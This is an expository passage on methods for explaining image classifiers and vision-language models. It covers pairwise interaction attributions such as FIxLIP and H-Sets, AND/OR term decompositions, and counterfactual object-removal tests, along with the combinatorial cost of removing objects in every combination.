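In a simpler task, Taylor-CAM suggested a rule that Lerman and colleagues had not expected. The network had to answer "stop" if a picture contained a car and a yield sign, drawn as a rectangle and a red triangle. In some pictures, the strongest interactions linked one car with the other cars and left out the sign. Lerman and colleagues concluded that the network was checking that there was a car and that no car was red. Every object had a different colour, so if no car was red, the red object had to be the sign. Removing the sign and recolouring a car would test this directly.

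They also describe an interaction that the method can miss. Suppose the question asks for the colour of the circle furthest from a pink square, and the two furthest circles are both blue. If the furthest one is changed, the answer is still blue, so the method may not detect that circle's interaction with the square. This resembles the conditional rule, where either Box2 or the B can keep the answer the same when the other is changed.

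### Newer interaction methods

In *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025), Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues measured interactions in CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image. Their method, FIxLIP, hides random image patches and words, then fits a formula with one number for each patch or word and one for each pair. They tested it on grids of four photographs with a caption naming one to four of the objects. They scored explanations by how well they connected each word to the right photograph, and random explanations score 0.25.

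| Method | 1 object named | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP, gradient-based map | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| FIxLIP with Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The maps that don't score pairs fall almost to chance as the caption names more objects. Part of the gap is inevitable, since a map with one score per patch can't show which word a patch belongs to. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) also scores pairs of words and image regions, but without hiding anything. Both methods were tested on links between words and regions, which is different from finding a rule about two objects in the picture.

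Some interaction methods produce an ordinary heatmap. In *H-Sets*, Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) use second derivatives to find groups of pixels that act together in photograph classifiers. They found SoftPlus too noisy, so they used another smooth replacement for ReLU. On all four ImageNet networks, replacing the pixels that H-Sets scored highest reduced accuracy more than replacing those that IG scored highest. Each H-Sets map took 16 to 46 seconds, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 seconds for IG.

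However, H-Sets would be a poor test for telling AND from OR. It keeps only pairs whose second derivative exceeds a positive threshold, so it drops the negative interactions that OR produces. It also tends to group pixels from the same segment of the image, so it is more likely to pick out parts of one object than relations between objects.

Another approach is to write the rule as a sum of terms. *Quantifying and Analyzing the Generalization Power of a DNN* (2025) proves that a model made of AND and OR terms can reproduce a network's output on every masked version of an input. When Box2 selects Box1, three AND terms are enough: +1 if Box1 and Box2 are present, +1 if the B is present, and −1 if Box2 and the B are present. An OR rule can be written as one OR term or as a sum of three AND terms, so several descriptions can fit the same outputs. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries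 of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) uses a fitting method that favours few terms. Matching the outputs doesn't prove that the network calculates the answer in the same steps.

### Removing objects from photographs

Deleting a white box from a black picture leaves a normal picture, but a photograph with a black hole in it may be unlike any image the network was trained on. The network's answer may then change because of the hole rather than the missing object. *What Do They See?* (2026) therefore fills the gap with realistic background when it removes objects from driving scenes.

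Image editors can introduce errors. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used an editor to remove one object from each photograph, then discarded edits that changed too much of the image or the wrong part of it. Only 35.5 percent of the candidates in one dataset and 41.1 percent in the other passed. As a control, the same editor reproduced photographs without removing anything. Removing an object shifted the eight models' answers more than reproducing the photograph did, so editing traces alone don't explain the effect. In a blind check of 60 edited pairs, 93.3 percent of the judgments confirmed that the right object was gone. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) compares three removal methods and adds a manual review of the regions to remove.

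The larger gap is that *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (Wen, Madinei and Eckstein, 2026) removed only one object at a time. The study made 1,306 edited versions of 307 photographs, each missing one object, to see which objects mattered most to the descriptions that 19 models wrote. Under the conditional rule, such a test would find only Box1. Testing every combination of the three to six removable objects in each photograph would take 7,808 images, about five times the 1,613 the study used.

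The number of combinations doubles with each added object, so ten objects need 1,024 images and twenty need more than a million. Deleting only one or two objects at a time reduces the twenty-object case to 211 images, but this misses an object that either of two others can replace.

These tests also require deciding what counts as an object. Wen and colleagues had a language model list the objects and excluded backgrounds such as sky and ground. They merged nearby objects of the same type and left out anything that covered more than 30 percent of the image. These choices suit a study of scene descriptions, but a dog classifier might recognise the Great Pyrenees by the snow around it. A test that never removes the snow will not find that rule, even if it tries every combination of the other objects.
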